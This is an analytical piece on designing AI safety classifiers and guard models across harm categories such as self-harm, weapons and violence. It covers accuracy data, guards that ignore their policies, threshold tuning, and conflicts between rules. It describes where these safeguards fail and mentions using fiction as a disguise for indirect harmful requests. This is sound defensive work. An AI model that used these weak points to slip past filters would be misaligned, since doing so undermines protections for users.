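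OpenAI said at the time that it used an internal version in this way for both biology and self-harm. In both, a small, fast classifier picked out relevant content, and the reasoning model then placed it in a detailed taxonomy to determine the best response. The later system card for GPT-6 Astra lists only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for its two-stage monitor, so OpenAI may have changed the design or run self-harm through a separate system. The earlier design is still the best evidence that very different categories can share a reasoning model.

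The policy-reading guard takes a lot of computation to share. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computation. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the guard, and it suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

Applying several policies at once is difficult too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a guard as correct on a text only if it gets every policy right. The larger open model was correct on 46.3% of texts and OpenAI's internal model on 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these figures. If there were ten policies and the mistakes were independent, 46.3% overall would mean about 93% on each. A busy service would still make many mistakes at that rate.

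A guard can also appear to follow a policy while relying mostly on what it has already learned to treat as harmful. Li, Zhao and Xiao tested this in *LPG* (2026) by deleting the one rule that a text broke. The text then complied with the policy, so the verdict should have changed to safe. The guard from *DynaGuard* (2025), built for custom policies, made that change only 36% of the time, compared with 82% for a general model that reasoned before giving its verdict. Shuffling the rules also cut the *DynaGuard* guard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

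A shared guard would have a serious fault if its verdicts barely depended on the policy, because replacing a weapons policy with a self-harm policy would then change little of its behaviour. A developer could easily test for this in every category by deleting a rule and seeing whether the verdicts change.

Newer guards for AI agents have not fully solved the problem. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on policies of 1 to 100 rules. Their 4-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the time on their own test but 71.8% on one from the DynaGuard project. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that training on written policies raised its guard's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with similar policies, but made little difference on two others. A guard that works well with a weapons policy therefore needs new testing before it is used for self-harm.

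Categories can also share a classifier but have separate thresholds, as OpenAI's moderation service allows. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues built this option into their classifiers, but left all seven thresholds at 0.5 in their tests because the data they would have used for tuning contained no harmless prompts. Tuning on those data would have favoured lower thresholds without counting the extra false positives. Setting separate thresholds therefore requires realistic harmless examples related to each category, such as crime novels for violence and nurses' questions for self-harm.

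Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier could in principle work with several constitutions. The company could write one for self-harm, generate new training data from it and reuse the rest of the pipeline. A probe for each category would add very little computation, and some evidence suggests that the main model's activations contain the necessary information. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple readout to identify ten kinds of harm from a model's activations. For suicide and self-harm, the readout ranked a prompt from that category above one about another harm 94.9% of the time. This shows that a probe can distinguish kinds of harm, but because all the prompts were harmful, the test didn't measure whether a probe can tell a person at risk from a nurse.

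Cunningham and colleagues tested their system only with a constitution for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system uses little compute because it sends just 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. If it sent a different 5.5% for each of five categories, the larger classifier would check 27.5% of traffic and use about five times as much compute. The system would also still handle short threats and crises that develop over several conversations poorly.

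### Merging categories when data are scarce

Developers sometimes merge categories because they have too few examples to train a classifier for each. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues started with about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets and a standard list of 12 hazards. They put violent crime and all kinds of weapons in one category, partly because there was too little public data on weapons and partly because the two subjects share features that a classifier can use.

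The merged category was one of the easiest to detect. The strongest guard tested had an F1 score of 0.775 on it, higher than on any other category. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. But a request for help with a nerve agent and a request for help with a beating get the same label. If most of the test prompts were about ordinary violence, a good score on the merged category could hide poor results on nerve agents.

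The researchers kept self-harm separate because its signals didn't combine well with any other category, which left it with only about 1,300 examples. A classifier trained on such unbalanced data can do well overall while almost never flagging self-harm, so they gave the rare examples roughly eight times as much weight in training, by their formula. In a small test model, the weighting raised the F1 score for self-harm from 0.196 to 0.573.

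Training separate classifiers on few examples is not a very good option, but merging self-harm with violence would be worse, because the two need opposite responses to a flag. A developer could merge categories in a fast first stage that only looks for possible harm, then use a guard model that reads a written policy to separate them before anything happens to the user. OpenAI recommends its guard model for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, so it is a reasonable choice for this second stage.

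### Requests that belong to two categories

Classifiers learn little from public data about requests that fall into more than one harm category. Only 13 of the 25,997 harmful prompts in the main training set of da Cruz Filho and colleagues had two labels, partly because the guard model that labelled the data usually gives only one. A classifier trained on such labels may treat a question about poison as either a weapons question or a self-harm question, when it could be both.

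Suppose a user who has talked about wanting to die asks how much of a garden pesticide is dangerous. The system might refuse and flag the account for review under the weapons rule, whereas under the self-harm rule the model should withhold the amount but keep talking, ask directly about suicide and help the user reach someone.

The strictest rule that applies should determine which facts the model withholds, and the danger to the user should determine how the model treats the user. The self-harm and weapons rules both already withhold the amount. A flat refusal could do great harm to a person in crisis, while a kind reply or a helpline number doesn't help a poisoner. The self-harm rule should therefore take precedence for the conversation, even if the classifier scores weapons higher. Any action against the account should wait until a person has seen both flags.

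The answer changes if someone has already swallowed the pesticide. The model should then first tell the user to call an ambulance or a poison centre and explain basic first aid. Someone could die if a weapons filter blocked this reply because it named a toxic chemical, and the first aid advice would be of almost no use to an attacker.

Suppose a novelist wants a scene in which a cult releases nerve gas in a railway station. The rule for fiction allows the panic, the deaths and the cult leader's reasoning, but the weapons rule should take precedence for the chemistry, because someone could copy working instructions out of the novel and use them. The system shouldn't discard the whole scene, though. If a classifier stops the answer, the model can rewrite the scene without the technical detail, which is perhaps a paragraph.

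The fictional purpose should not make the weapons classifier less sensitive. Karne's instructions for writing indirect requests suggested using fiction as a disguise, for example by asking how a character might take money from an elderly neighbour. If the novelist's earlier messages suggest that they are suicidal and the character's death resembles their own situation, the self-harm rule should also take precedence over the fiction rule. Asking how the writer is feeling does little harm if the concern is mistaken.

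A suicidal user may also threaten someone else, for example by writing that an ex-partner will die too. The model should keep supporting the user, but the threat should go to a human reviewer under the rules for violence. Privacy is a weaker reason to keep the conversation confidential when another person is at risk and doesn't know it.

None of these rules works if separate filters act as soon as they detect something. A weapons filter that cuts off the answer first would leave the suicidal user with a refusal, however good the self-harm system was. Each category can have its own detectors, but one shared stage should collect all the scores and choose the response. The developer would have to write test conversations for that stage, since the public datasets contain few of them.
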